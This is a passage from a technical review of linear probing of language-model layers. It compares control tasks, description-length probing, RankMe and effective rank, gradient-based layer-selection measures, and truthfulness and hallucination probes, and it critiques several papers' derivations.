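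Assigning random tags to words does not suit tasks in which the probe labels whole texts or states, but a similar control can be used. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

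Control tasks assume that only the probe can learn random labels, with no help from the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after a prompting-based probe, which other tests had shown to be the most selective, reached 74.48% on a control task. The random tag depends on the word, which hidden states encode. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on the layer, and low selectivity may mean either that the probe is too powerful or that the layer represents words clearly.

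Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, take a different approach and measure how hard the probe has to work. They imagine that Alice must send the labels to Bob, who already has the hidden states. She sends a first small batch in a plain code. Both then train the same probe on that batch, and she uses its predictions to compress the next batch, after which they retrain on everything sent so far. In their experiments, the first batch is 0.1% of the data and the total roughly doubles each time. The length of the message is

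$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after batch $i$, $S$ is the number of batches and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A layer gets a short message if a probe can predict well after seeing only a few examples. Accuracy ignores this and looks only at the final probe.

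On the same part-of-speech task, an MLP probe scored 97.5% on ELMo's first layer and 97.3% on its second, but the second layer scored higher with another random seed. The message lengths, 96 kilobits for the first layer and 115 for the second, kept their order across seeds. Measuring message length also exposed memorisation. On the embedding layer, the probe scored higher on the control task (96.3%) than on real tags (93.7%), but the control labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173.

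Description length favours ELMo's first layer, while selectivity favours its second. A layer gets a shorter description length for offering any shortcut that lets a probe learn quickly, including word identity, but offering word identity lowers its selectivity. Two versions of description length can also disagree. Besides the batch-by-batch code, Voita and Titov used a variational code, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Over seven tasks, the variational code was always shorter for the first layer, but the batch-by-batch code was slightly shorter for the second on recognising named entities and classifying relations. These are also the two tasks on which the second layer had the higher accuracy.

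Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the most accurate probe available rather than a simple one, because every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter one. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it. This is right if the aim is to measure mutual information. But by the argument above, an ideal probe on all the token vectors would show no middle-layer peak, and Pimentel and colleagues themselves call for a more formal definition of "ease of extraction". For comparing layers, it is probably most informative to run both a linear probe and an MLP. If a middle layer's lead over a later layer shrinks with the MLP, as in the toy network, the lead comes from how the middle layer arranges its information. If the lead survives, either the later layer has made the information hard to reach even for a nonlinear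 probe, or the token's vector no longer contains it.

### Where the gains arise

If accuracy peaks at layer 6 of a 12-layer model, it doesn't follow that the model computes the relevant feature around layer 6, even if the probe has passed every control. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) show this in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*

They probed seven BERT models, each trained on a different language, for parts of speech and sentence structure. For each layer they measured the *local gain*, which is how much a probe improves when it sees that layer together with the one below, compared with the one below alone:

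$$\text{gain}_\ell = \text{Acc}([h_\ell; h_{\ell-1}]) - \text{Acc}(h_{\ell-1})$$

They then set negative gains to zero and expressed each layer's gain as a share of the total. The probes were MLPs with 64 hidden units, and every accuracy was a mean over ten random seeds. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| What the probe predicts | Layer with highest accuracy | Layer with largest gain | Share of gains from layers 1–3 |
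|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, where it is the word's most frequent one | 3.6 | 2.1 | 75.7% |
| Part of speech, where it is a less frequent one | 6.1 | 1.3 | 76.5% |
| Position of the word's parent in the syntax tree | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67.1% |
| Position of its grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61.5% |

Accuracy usually peaks near the middle, but most of the improvement comes in the first three layers. The middle layers benefit from what earlier layers put into the residual stream and add relatively little themselves. This pattern is clearest for the less frequent parts of speech, which require context to identify ("love" can be a verb or a noun). Their accuracy peaks later than that of the frequent ones, but their largest gain comes earlier, typically as soon as the model can use context.

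The models vary a lot. The first three layers contributed only 27.5% of the gains for predicting the parent in the Hebrew model, but 79.1% in the Czech one. Kunz and Kuhlmann also point out that the residual stream could let information skip a layer, and that their shares ignore losses. Setting negative gains to zero also means that random noise adds a little to every layer's total. Since there are nine later layers and only three early ones, the true share of the early layers may be somewhat higher. Large decoders may not show the same pattern on a task such as hallucination detection, since a model can work out grammar from a few neighbouring words.

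A hypothesis about intermediate layers must therefore explain both why accuracy rises and why it later falls, and the two may have different causes. If richer representations improve accuracy, RankMe should rise most in the layers where accuracy rises most. A measure that changes little in layers 1 to 3 and then peaks at layer 6 would peak where accuracy does but would not account for most of the improvement.

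### When a measure fails

If a measure fails one of these tests, the hypothesis behind it may still be right, because each test checks both that the property affects accuracy and that the measure tracks the property. A failure shows that at least one of these claims is wrong, but not which one.

Stretching one direction a thousandfold with the matrix $A$ above sharply lowers RankMe but doesn't change the accuracy of the best linear probe. The stretched vectors still distinguish exactly the same meanings, so the mismatch shows that RankMe no longer measures richness here, not that the hypothesis of rich semantic information is wrong. Something similar could happen between real layers if a few coordinates grow very large with depth.

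Wang and colleagues found that the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension (ID) was often a poor choice for hallucination detection. They kept the capacity hypothesis but proposed that ID has two peaks, an earlier one from abstract meaning and a later one from surface details of the next word. They designed FEPoID to select the earlier peak. Changing the measure is a reasonable response to a failed test, but if every failure leads to a new measure, no result can count against the hypothesis.

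The best way to guard against a faulty measure is to check it separately on cases where the property is known. Skean and colleagues' test with repeated tokens is most useful for this purpose. It provides little evidence about accuracy, but repetition makes a text more redundant by construction, and prompt entropy fell, as it should if it tracks redundancy. If prompt entropy later failed to predict accuracy, that would therefore count more heavily against the compression hypothesis than the failure of an unchecked measure. Using several measures of the same property also helps. If curvature and prompt entropy both failed, blaming the measure would be much less convincing than if only one did.

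## The first hypothesis: rich semantic information

The first hypothesis claims that intermediate layers produce diverse vectors, meaning that the vectors for different texts spread over many directions. It also claims that this diversity reflects what the texts mean rather than, say, which words they contain. RankMe, the measure Wang and colleagues chose for this hypothesis, addresses only the first claim, because its formula uses only the vectors.

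### How RankMe counts directions

To compute RankMe for a layer, one stacks the vectors of $N$ texts into a matrix $Z$ with one row per text and $d$ columns. A singular value decomposition then finds a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value $\sigma_k$ that shows how far the vectors extend along it. RankMe turns the singular values into shares of their total and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

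$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{RankMe}(Z) = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

If the four singular values are (1, 1, 1, 1), each share is 1/4, the entropy is log 4 and RankMe is 4. If they are (10, 1, 1, 1), the first share is 10/13 and the other three are 1/13 each, so the entropy is about 0.79 and RankMe is about 2.2. RankMe is lower in the second case because, although the vectors still use four directions, three of them are weak. The highest possible value is $N$ or $d$, whichever is smaller.

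For hallucination detection, Wang and colleagues computed RankMe over the 10,000 training and validation answers in each question-answering dataset, representing each answer by the vector of its last token. A high value means that the vectors of different answers point in many different directions. Prompt entropy instead measures how the tokens within one answer spread out.

### Why more directions could help a probe

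Wang and colleagues justify RankMe with Cover's theorem, a result from 1965 about how often a flat boundary can separate two classes of points. There are $2^N$ ways to assign $N$ points to two classes. If the points have $d$ coordinates and are in general position (in a plane, this means that no three lie on one line), the number of assignments that a linear probe with a bias can separate perfectly is

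$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{N-1}{k}.$$

For the four corners of a square, this gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable assignments out of 16. The two exceptions put one pair of diagonally opposite corners in one class and the remaining pair in the other. A third coordinate that lifts one corner off the plane adds 2 to the count, so all 16 become separable.

With many points, the change is abrupt. A linear probe can separate almost none of the possible assignments of 1,000 points to two classes when the points have 400 coordinates, about half when they have 500, and almost all when they have 600. So a task is more likely to be linearly separable at a layer whose vectors vary in more directions.

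But the theorem is only about fitting points the probe has already seen, and almost all the labellings it counts are arbitrary. The hidden states of LLaMA-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates, so if they are in general position, a linear probe could perfectly fit nearly any labelling of 8,000 answers, including one produced by coin flips. Fitting random labels would not help the probe classify new answers.

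Cover's theorem also counts every coordinate equally, however little the vectors vary along it. Representations with singular values (10, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) are equivalent under the theorem, but their RankMe scores are about 2.2 and 4. Weighting weak directions less is reasonable only if real probes have trouble using them, and Cover's theorem doesn't support that extra assumption.

### Two definitions of effective rank

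RankMe is one version of *effective rank*. Another version squares the singular values before computing the shares. The values (10, 1, 1, 1) then become (100, 1, 1, 1), and the effective rank drops from 2.2 to about 1.2.

The two versions can differ far more than this. Suppose a layer's vectors vary around zero along 1,000 directions, each with a singular value of 1. Both versions give 1,000. If we add the same vector to every hidden state, in a new direction that gets a singular value of 100, RankMe falls to 724 and the squared version falls to 2.5. A linear probe does exactly as well as before, because its bias can cancel the addition. A layer that varied evenly along only 100 directions would look less diverse than this one by RankMe but far more diverse by the squared version. Subtracting the average vector first would avoid the problem, but the formulas in Wang and colleagues and in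 Skean and colleagues don't include this step.

The difference between the two definitions also undermines a theorem by Skean and colleagues. Their entropy $S_1$ uses the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, which are the squared singular values. Theorem 1 of their preprint states that

$$\text{EffRank}(Z) \le \exp(S_1(Z)),$$

and the proof in the appendix defines effective rank with the unsquared values, as RankMe does. For (10, 1, 1, 1), the inequality would require 2.2 to be at most 1.2.

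The proof mistakenly rescales both the singular values and the eigenvalues to sum to 1 but still treats each eigenvalue as the square of a singular value. This is possible only if there is a single nonzero value, because otherwise the squares of numbers that sum to 1 add up to less than 1. Squaring increases the share of the largest values, so the correct inequality is the reverse. (If effective rank is defined with squares, the two sides are equal.) High entropy therefore guarantees high RankMe on the same vectors, but the converse, which Skean and colleagues infer, doesn't hold.

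A second theorem in the same preprint has a similar weakness. It links dataset entropy, the spread of the average vectors of different prompts, to InfoNCE, the loss that is low when a layer can match two corrupted copies of the same prompt. For $N$ prompts, Skean and colleagues show that

$$\log N - \text{InfoNCE} \le I(X;Z) \le H(Z),$$

and conclude that a layer needs high entropy to be robust. The inequality holds for the ordinary entropy $H(Z)$ of a discrete variable, but the appendix only calls dataset entropy "analogous" to it. Imagine 1,000 prompts whose vectors lie at different points on a circle. If both copies of each prompt land on the same point, a sufficiently sharp comparison can match them all, so InfoNCE is close to 0 and the left side is close to log 1,000, or 6.9. But the points use only two directions, so their dataset entropy is at most log 2, or 0.7.

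These errors don't affect Skean and colleagues' measurements, but the measurements provide little support for the diversity claim either. Dataset entropy, their closest measure to RankMe, was inversely related to task scores in Pythia-410M, which would mean that the layers with the most diverse prompt vectors tended to do worse.

### What RankMe predicts for image models

Garrido and colleagues introduced RankMe in 2023 to compare image encoders trained without labels, not to choose a layer. They found that encoders with higher RankMe values tended to do better when tested with linear probes. They computed it on the output of the projector, a small network added on top of the encoder during training and discarded afterwards. They were mainly concerned about collapse, in which an encoder maps very different images to vectors along just a few directions.

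Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested RankMe much more broadly. They computed RankMe on the encoder's own output for 260 image models and compared it with classification accuracy on six datasets. They measured accuracy with a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. The table shows rank correlations across models.

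| Dataset | RankMe, linear probe | RankMe divided by vector length, linear probe | RankMe, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.37 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 0.38 | −0.10 | 0.47 |
| Flowers-102 (flower species) | 0.09 | −0.20 | 0.31 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.42 | −0.55 | 0.56 |

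RankMe correlates positively with accuracy on all six datasets, though with the linear probe the correlation is weak and, for Flowers-102, not statistically significant. Models with longer vectors can reach higher RankMe values, and dividing RankMe by vector length removes most of this advantage. The correlation with the linear probe then disappears on five datasets and becomes clearly negative on EuroSAT (middle column).

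Every layer of a transformer has vectors of the same length, so RankMe will be less useful for comparing layers within one model if it predicts accuracy across models largely because better models have longer vectors. Dividing RankMe by vector length may overcorrect, though. In tests with artificial data, Arputharaj and colleagues found that when a few directions dominate, RankMe grows more slowly than vector length, so the division penalises models with long vectors. The fair correlation is probably somewhere between the first two columns.

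In the artificial data, RankMe also changed little when the directions were already of nearly equal strength. It is better at detecting a severe collapse than at ranking two healthy sets of vectors. Arputharaj and colleagues suggest that it may be a poor guide to quality because effective rank counts every direction with high variance, including those that carry no information about the classes. In the same study, intrinsic dimension was the most reliable predictor, with lower values associated with higher accuracy.

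All of this evidence comes from comparing the final outputs of different image models. It gives some reason to avoid a layer whose vectors have collapsed, but much less reason to expect a language model's best layer to be the one with the highest RankMe.

### Do intermediate layers encode more meaning?

Testing the second claim requires tasks that depend on meaning. Wang and colleagues include three in an appendix. Odd Man Out asks whether someone has replaced a noun or verb in a sentence with a random word of the same part of speech. AG's News requires sorting news articles into four topics, and DBPedia requires sorting descriptions of Wikipedia entries into 14 categories, such as artist, animal or building. The linear probes are the same ones that produced the AG's News scores discussed earlier, on seven neighbouring layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B. FEPoID picks the middle layer of the seven.

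| Layer relative to the selected one | Odd Man Out | AG's News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.8180 | 0.9830 | 0.8318 |
| −2 | 0.8207 | 0.9836 | 0.8227 |
| −1 | 0.8217 | 0.9835 | 0.8398 |
| 0 | 0.8252 | 0.9837 | 0.8386 |
| +1 | 0.8226 | 0.9833 | 0.8175 |
| +2 | 0.8185 | 0.9837 | 0.7969 |
| +3 | 0.8170 | 0.9828 | 0.7748 |

(The appendix calls these scores AUROC in the text and accuracy in the caption.)

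Wang and colleagues conclude that the selected layer is where the model encodes abstract semantic information, but their results are much less decisive. Scores on AG's News are flat across layers, and a classifier can often recognise a news topic from individual words. On Odd Man Out, the selected layer scores best, but all seven scores lie within 0.0082 of one another. The scores rise steadily up to the selected layer and fall steadily after it. Seven independent random numbers would follow this pattern only 0.4% of the time, but the scores of neighbouring layers are not independent.

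Only DBPedia shows a sizeable difference. Its score peaks one layer before the selected layer and drops by 0.065 over the next four layers, which looks like a real loss of accessible information about categories. But these probes can be erratic. On PsiLoQA, a question-answering dataset, the score falls by 0.093 from the selected layer to the next and then partly recovers.

The larger problem is that the appendix doesn't compare the selected layer with the final layer. The hypothesis is meant to explain why a middle layer beats the last one, but probes within three layers of the selected layer can't show whether the last layer encodes less meaning. The decline on DBPedia suggests that it might, but the curve could recover in later layers.

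### A dip in the middle

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tracked meaning and wording through all layers and found that both were often hard to recover from the middle layers. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, before and after instruction tuning, and two models trained to produce text embeddings.

Their first test used groups of three sentences. For example, "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" has a paraphrase, "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and a distractor that changes only "inside" to "outside". A layer passes if the vectors of the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the distances were random, a layer would pass a third of the time.

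When the readout was the mean over tokens, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. It was generally higher in later layers, but similar wording still caused many errors there. Models trained for embeddings were nearly perfect on a dataset where the distractor names a different person or place, but they did poorly when only an attribute or relation changed.

For the second test, Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the input token from its hidden state. Accuracy started high in the early layers, reached its lowest point around the middle, partly recovered, and fell again near the output. So the middle layers seem to make surface form harder to read, as we would expect if they replaced it with meaning.

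This result depends somewhat on the probe, which learns a matrix that maps hidden states back to the model's input embeddings. The matrix starts as the identity matrix. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, it has over nine million entries, but the training set has only about 150,000 tokens. The probe may therefore do badly in the middle layers partly because the hidden states there are far from the input embeddings, even if they still identify the token.

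In the third test, the most relevant to the hypothesis, Rizwan and colleagues measured performance on tasks from MTEB, the text-embedding benchmark that Skean and colleagues also used. On classification, retrieval, sentence similarity and deciding whether two texts match, scores rose at first, dipped in the middle layers and recovered near the final layer. The embedding models' scores levelled off or rose slowly in those middle layers instead. Clustering and reranking scores had no such dip in any model. The highest scores usually came in the last few layers, though not always in the final one.

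They also trained linear probes to tell which sense of a word a sentence uses, such as whether "bank" means a river bank or a financial one. On two 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, accuracy again fell in the middle layers and then partly recovered, but the later layers did no better than the early ones. This suggests the dip isn't just a result of averaging the tokens.

These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Skean and colleagues. Both groups found that the final layer is often not the best and that prompt entropy falls in the middle of decoders. But Skean and colleagues found that performance often peaks around the middle, while Rizwan and colleagues found the dip there, at about 40% to 60% of the way through. The models and the selection of tasks differ, and nobody has yet run both sets of models on the same tasks with the same readout to find out which difference matters.

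Rizwan and colleagues also describe the dip inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that lexical and semantic signals both degrade in the middle layers, but in the conclusion they describe semantic performance there as nearly constant. Either version is a problem for the hypothesis that middle layers do better because they are unusually rich in meaning, since meaning doesn't become easier to read just because surface form becomes harder to read.

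### Evidence from brain imaging

Brain imaging offers more favourable but indirect evidence. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies comparing models with brain activity recorded while people read, listen or watch. They concluded that the evidence supports an advantage for intermediate layers. In most of the studies, researchers fit a linear map from a model's hidden states to the recorded activity, which is essentially a probe with brain activity as its label.

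If intermediate layers predict brain activity best, they may encode something closer to what people understand. One reviewed study by Merlin and Toneva gives this some support. Even after they controlled for information about individual words and for how well the model predicts the next word, the model still partly predicted activity in the brain's language regions.

However, diversity alone can also improve such predictions, because a linear map can fit more patterns when the vectors vary in more directions. Lin and colleagues, in another study covered by the review, compared trained models with untrained ones of the same architecture and vector length. After this control, larger models no longer matched the brain better than smaller ones. Layers of one model have the same vector length but can differ in effective rank, so comparing them requires a similar control before a better match counts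 as evidence of meaning.

### Surface detail also adds directions

RankMe also measures the diversity of the vectors rather than their meaning, and the two can differ greatly at the embedding layer. At layer 0, the last token's vector depends only on which token it is. If every answer ends with a full stop, all the vectors are identical and RankMe is 1. If a length limit cuts the answers off at thousands of different words, RankMe may be in the hundreds or thousands, even though each vector contains no information about the rest of its answer.

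LLaMA often hit such a limit in the hallucination experiments. Later layers add to the embedding, so some of the diversity at any depth may come from the final word. The partial recovery of token identity that Rizwan and colleagues observed would also restore surface detail in later layers. A layer could therefore have a high RankMe for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is true, which may partly explain why RankMe is a weak guide for choosing a layer in those experiments.

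A low RankMe value can be just as misleading. Suppose that true and false answers differ along one direction, while names, dates and phrasing vary along 99 stronger ones. Removing those 99 directions would cut RankMe from almost 100 to 1, but it could only make the answers easier to classify with a probe. A low value clearly indicates a problem only when the missing directions were needed for the task.

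A test with paraphrases could separate the two claims better than RankMe does. For each layer, one could measure the distance between the vectors of sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning, and compare it with the distance between the vectors of paraphrases. If rich semantic information explains the advantage of intermediate layers, the ratio of the first distance to the second should be highest in the layers where probes do best. The three-sentence test of Rizwan and colleagues is a rough version of this comparison, and the middle layers did worst on it.

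## The second hypothesis: features aligned with the task

Under the second hypothesis, certain layers already represent the distinction a probe has to learn, which makes the probe easier to train there. One layer might suit a probe for parts of speech and another a probe for false answers, so the best layer should change with the task.

This prediction is easiest to test when the texts stay the same and only the labels change. RankMe, curvature and intrinsic dimension (ID) depend only on the vectors, so each selects the same layer whatever the labels are and can't account for a shift in the oracle layer. Kunz and Kuhlmann's results come close to such a test. In the same BERT models, accuracy peaked at an earlier layer for words with their usual part of speech than for positions in the syntax tree.

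### Measures that use the labels

Wang and colleagues measure alignment in three ways, all of which start from a probe trained on the layer in question. *Validation loss* is the probe's average loss on held-out answers,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state for answer $i$, $y_i$ is its label and $\theta$ stands for the probe's weights. The loss is 0 if the probe always gives the correct label a probability of 1, and 0.69 if it always gives 0.5. Wang and colleagues pick the layer with the lowest loss.

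The other two measures use the gradient $g$, which lists how quickly the validation loss would change with each weight. *Relative gradient norm* (RGN) is the length of the gradient divided by the length of the weight vector:

$$\text{RGN} = \frac{\lVert g \rVert_2}{\lVert \theta \rVert_2}$$

Wang and colleagues pick the layer with the highest RGN, on the assumption that larger gradients make learning more efficient.

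The *gradient signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) is supposed to be high when different examples push the weights in the same direction. If $g_{ij}$ is the $j$-th component of the gradient from example $i$, the formula is

$$\text{SNR} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\frac{\text{Avg}_j(g_{ij})^2}{\text{Var}_j(g_{ij})}\right],$$

and again the highest value wins. But this formula doesn't compare examples. It takes the mean and variance over the components of one example's gradient, and averages over examples only afterwards. To compare examples, it would need the mean and variance over $i$ for each weight $j$.

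### Choosing layers to update

Both gradient measures come from research on which layers of a network to retrain. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) adapted image classifiers to new data using a small set of labelled examples. Researchers usually update the whole network or its last few layers, but Lee and colleagues updated a single block of layers and froze the rest. They call this *surgical fine-tuning*.

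The best block to update depended on how the new data differed from the old. It was the first block for corrupted images, a middle block for new subgroups within the same classes (such as different kinds of vegetables), and the last layer for changed labels. On a dataset of corrupted images, updating only the first block gave 82.8% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for updating the whole network. When Lee and colleagues reversed the order of the ten class labels, updating only the last layer gave 93.8%, compared with 85.9% for the whole network.

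Finding the best block this way takes one training run per block, so they also tried to choose layers automatically. One method used RGN to set each layer's learning rate, and another froze the layers with low SNR. RGN matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, although trying every block was better on six of them. SNR worked poorly even for this, its original purpose, doing worse than full fine-tuning on five datasets and reaching only 17.3% on the reversed labels.

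Updating a layer can improve a model even if that layer's output is a poor input for a classifier. Updating the first block works well for corrupted images because that block can learn to undo the corruption before the later layers process the image. But in ResNet-50, the probes that Alain and Bengio trained on layers near the input were wrong almost every time.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights of one block of a trained network. RGN was highest in whichever block they had damaged. When this was the first block, retraining it restored accuracy to 92.5%, while retraining any other single part of the network reached at most 68.8%. A high RGN therefore identified the part most in need of repair, whereas someone choosing a layer to probe wants one that already works.

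Wang and colleagues also use a different gradient. Lee and colleagues compared layers of one network, which all contribute to the same loss. Probing leaves the transformer frozen, so Wang and colleagues use the gradient of the loss with respect to each probe's weights. This means they compare separate classifiers, each with its own inputs and loss.

### What a large gradient means for a probe

A logistic probe shows why the layer with the largest gradient can be the wrong choice. It outputs a probability $p$ that the label $y$ is 1, and for a single example the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is

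$$g = (p - y)\,h.$$

The gradient is the probe's error multiplied by the hidden state. Suppose the hidden states at two layers have the same length, and the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 at the better layer and 0.5 at the worse one. Its errors are then 0.1 and 0.5, so the gradient at the better layer is one fifth as large. A rule that selects for large gradients would therefore pick the layer where the probe is only guessing.

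For many examples, the gradient is an average of such vectors, and these can cancel. If the probe answers 0.5 every time and the two classes are equally common, the average is

$$g = \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_0 - \mu_1),$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the mean hidden states of the two classes. A probe that has barely started training is in roughly this position. At that point a large gradient is a good sign, because it means that the class means are far apart and there is something for the probe to learn.

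After training, a large gradient is more likely to be a bad sign. A fully trained probe with no penalty on its weights has an average gradient of zero on its training data, so any gradient on the validation data comes from a mismatch between what the probe learned and what the new examples require. A high RGN can therefore suggest a promising layer before training and a poor fit to new examples afterward, but the definition in Wang and colleagues doesn't specify when to compute it. Choosing the layer with the lowest RGN wouldn't be a safe fix, because a layer with no information about the labels can have a small gradient both before and after training.

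RGN also depends on the scale of the hidden states. If every hidden state doubles in length, a probe with no bias makes the same predictions if its weights are halved. But its gradient is then twice as long and its weight vector half as long, so RGN is four times as high. Unless one rescales the hidden states first, a layer may have a higher RGN simply because its vectors are longer.

The problem with SNR is even simpler. In the printed formula, each component of an example's gradient contains the same factor, $p_i - y_i$. It appears squared in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving

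$$\text{SNR} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\frac{\text{Avg}_j(h_{ij})^2}{\text{Var}_j(h_{ij})}\right].$$

For a logistic probe, neither the labels nor the probe's weights affect this number. For an MLP probe with two classes, the validation label also cancels out, but the trained weights still matter. A measure that doesn't use the validation labels can't show how well a layer separates them. If Wang and colleagues' code follows the formula, the poor performance of SNR is very little evidence for or against the second hypothesis.

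### Validation loss is almost the result itself

Validation loss doesn't have these problems with direction, since a lower loss clearly means a better probe. But validation loss and the test score come from the same probe, layer and task. They differ only in the examples used and in how the probe's outputs are scored.

Apart from sampling noise and imperfect training, the layer with the lowest validation loss is the one with the most usable information. Saying that probes do best on this layer because its features suit the task adds very little. Validation loss can predict which layer will do best on the test set, but it doesn't explain why.

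Validation loss can still pick the wrong layer, because log loss depends on the probe's confidence, while AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples. Suppose two probes each get 90% of the answers right, but one always gives its preferred label a probability of 0.9 and the other always gives it 0.99. If they favour the same labels, they have the same accuracy and AUROC, but their losses are 0.33 and 0.47. Such a mistake would show that log loss is an imperfect stand-in for AUROC, not that the layer's features suit the task any less.

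### Testing alignment without the same score

One way out of the circle is to measure how far apart the classes are before training any probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses the ratio of the variance between classes to the variance within them to choose a layer for separating true statements from false ones. For two equally common classes, one version of this ratio is

$$R = \frac{\tfrac{1}{4}\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert^2}{\text{Avg}_i \lVert h_i - \mu_{y_i} \rVert^2}.$$

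In that study, the ratio for Llama-3.1-8B was highest at layer 12. Computing it requires labels but no classifier, so its results could differ from the probe's, which makes it a more useful test than validation loss.

The ratio can also mislead, because it counts variation in directions that a probe can ignore. Suppose one layer has class means 4 standard deviations apart in one direction, and the vectors vary equally within each class in 100 directions. $R$ is 0.04, yet a linear probe can reach 98% accuracy. At another layer, the means are 2 standard deviations apart and the vectors vary in 10 directions. $R$ is higher, at 0.1, but the best accuracy is only 84%.

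Wang and colleagues moved LLaMA's readout to the end of the first sentence, which raised AUROC but hardly changed ID. They found that a similar ratio, Fisher separation, rose about 8- to 21-fold on all five question-answering datasets, even on HotpotQA, where the silhouette score had not improved. This suggests that class separation explains the effect of moving the readout better than ID does. But they measured separation only at the selected layers, so the result doesn't show that separation is highest at the best layer.

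Another test would be to vary the number of labels used to train the probe. If middle layers do better because their features are easier to learn, their lead should be large with 100 labelled answers and shrink with 9,000. If the lead persisted with more labels, that would suggest that the final layer has lost the distinction or stores it in a form that the probe can't use. Voita and Titov's batch-by-batch message length combines these comparisons into one number, although a probe that relies on shortcuts can also score well on it.

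Under this hypothesis, layers should also rank differently on very different tasks. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested this in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* by training linear probes on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate true statements from false ones. For simple facts such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4. For arithmetic, accuracy rose in much later layers.

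Two of their tasks look almost identical. In one, a statement says how many of two listed cities are in a country, for example that exactly two of Paris and Marseille are in France. The model can check each city separately, and probes did well in early to middle layers. In the other, the list has five cities, so the model has to keep count, and probes improved only late in the network. The five-city statements are also longer, which complicates the comparison, but the difference in layers fits the hypothesis well.

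Still, these experiments mostly concern where a probe can first read a distinction. A probe can't read the result of a calculation the model hasn't done yet. This may explain why probes do badly on early layers, but not why they would do worse again on later layers, after the calculation is finished.

For closely related tasks, the best layers can be much closer together. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) treats the differences between three multiple-choice datasets as substantial, but probe accuracy peaks 15, 13 and 15 layers from the end. The second hypothesis is also consistent with this, because similar tasks may well need similar features. To make a prediction that could fail, one would have to say in advance which tasks count as similar.

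### Which layers and tokens reveal truthfulness

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) made an early comparison of layers in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They collected 6,084 true and false statements about six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained an MLP probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so the probe could not succeed just by learning facts about the test topic. They tested five layers in each of two 32-layer models, Meta's OPT-6.7b and LLaMA 2 7B.

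They then trained probes on all six topics and tested them on 245 sentences that OPT had generated itself.

| Layer | OPT, held-out topics (accuracy) | LLaMA 2, held-out topics (accuracy) | OPT, its own sentences (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% | 83.0% | 0.661 |
| 20 | 71.0% | 80.6% | 0.718 |
| 24 | 68.9% | 76.2% | 0.744 |
| 28 | 65.1% | 73.2% | 0.761 |
| 32 | 64.5% | 71.1% | 0.759 |

On held-out topics, both models performed best at a layer well before the final one. LLaMA 2's best layer was the earliest one tested, so its true peak may be even earlier. For sentences OPT generated itself, the ranking of the layers almost reversed, and the middle layer was the worst. Azaria and Mitchell say they have no good guess as to why.

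They report that layer 28's lead in accuracy was statistically significant, but they appear to have compared repeated training runs on the same 245 sentences. This leaves out the uncertainty from having so few sentences, which gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.03. The difference between layers 28 and 32 is therefore negligible, though the gap of 0.1 between layers 16 and 28 is probably real. If so, the best layer also depends on the kind of sentence, even when the model and the question, whether a sentence is true, stay the same.

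In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models answer questions freely, then trained linear probes at different layers and tokens to predict whether each answer was correct. Probes on middle to later layers often worked best. Correctness was easiest to predict from the tokens containing the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

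The table shows AUROC for two of the models, with the layer for each token chosen on validation data. WinoBias tests whether a model can identify who a pronoun refers to.

| Model and dataset | End of question | Last generated token | Last token of the answer itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, WinoBias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
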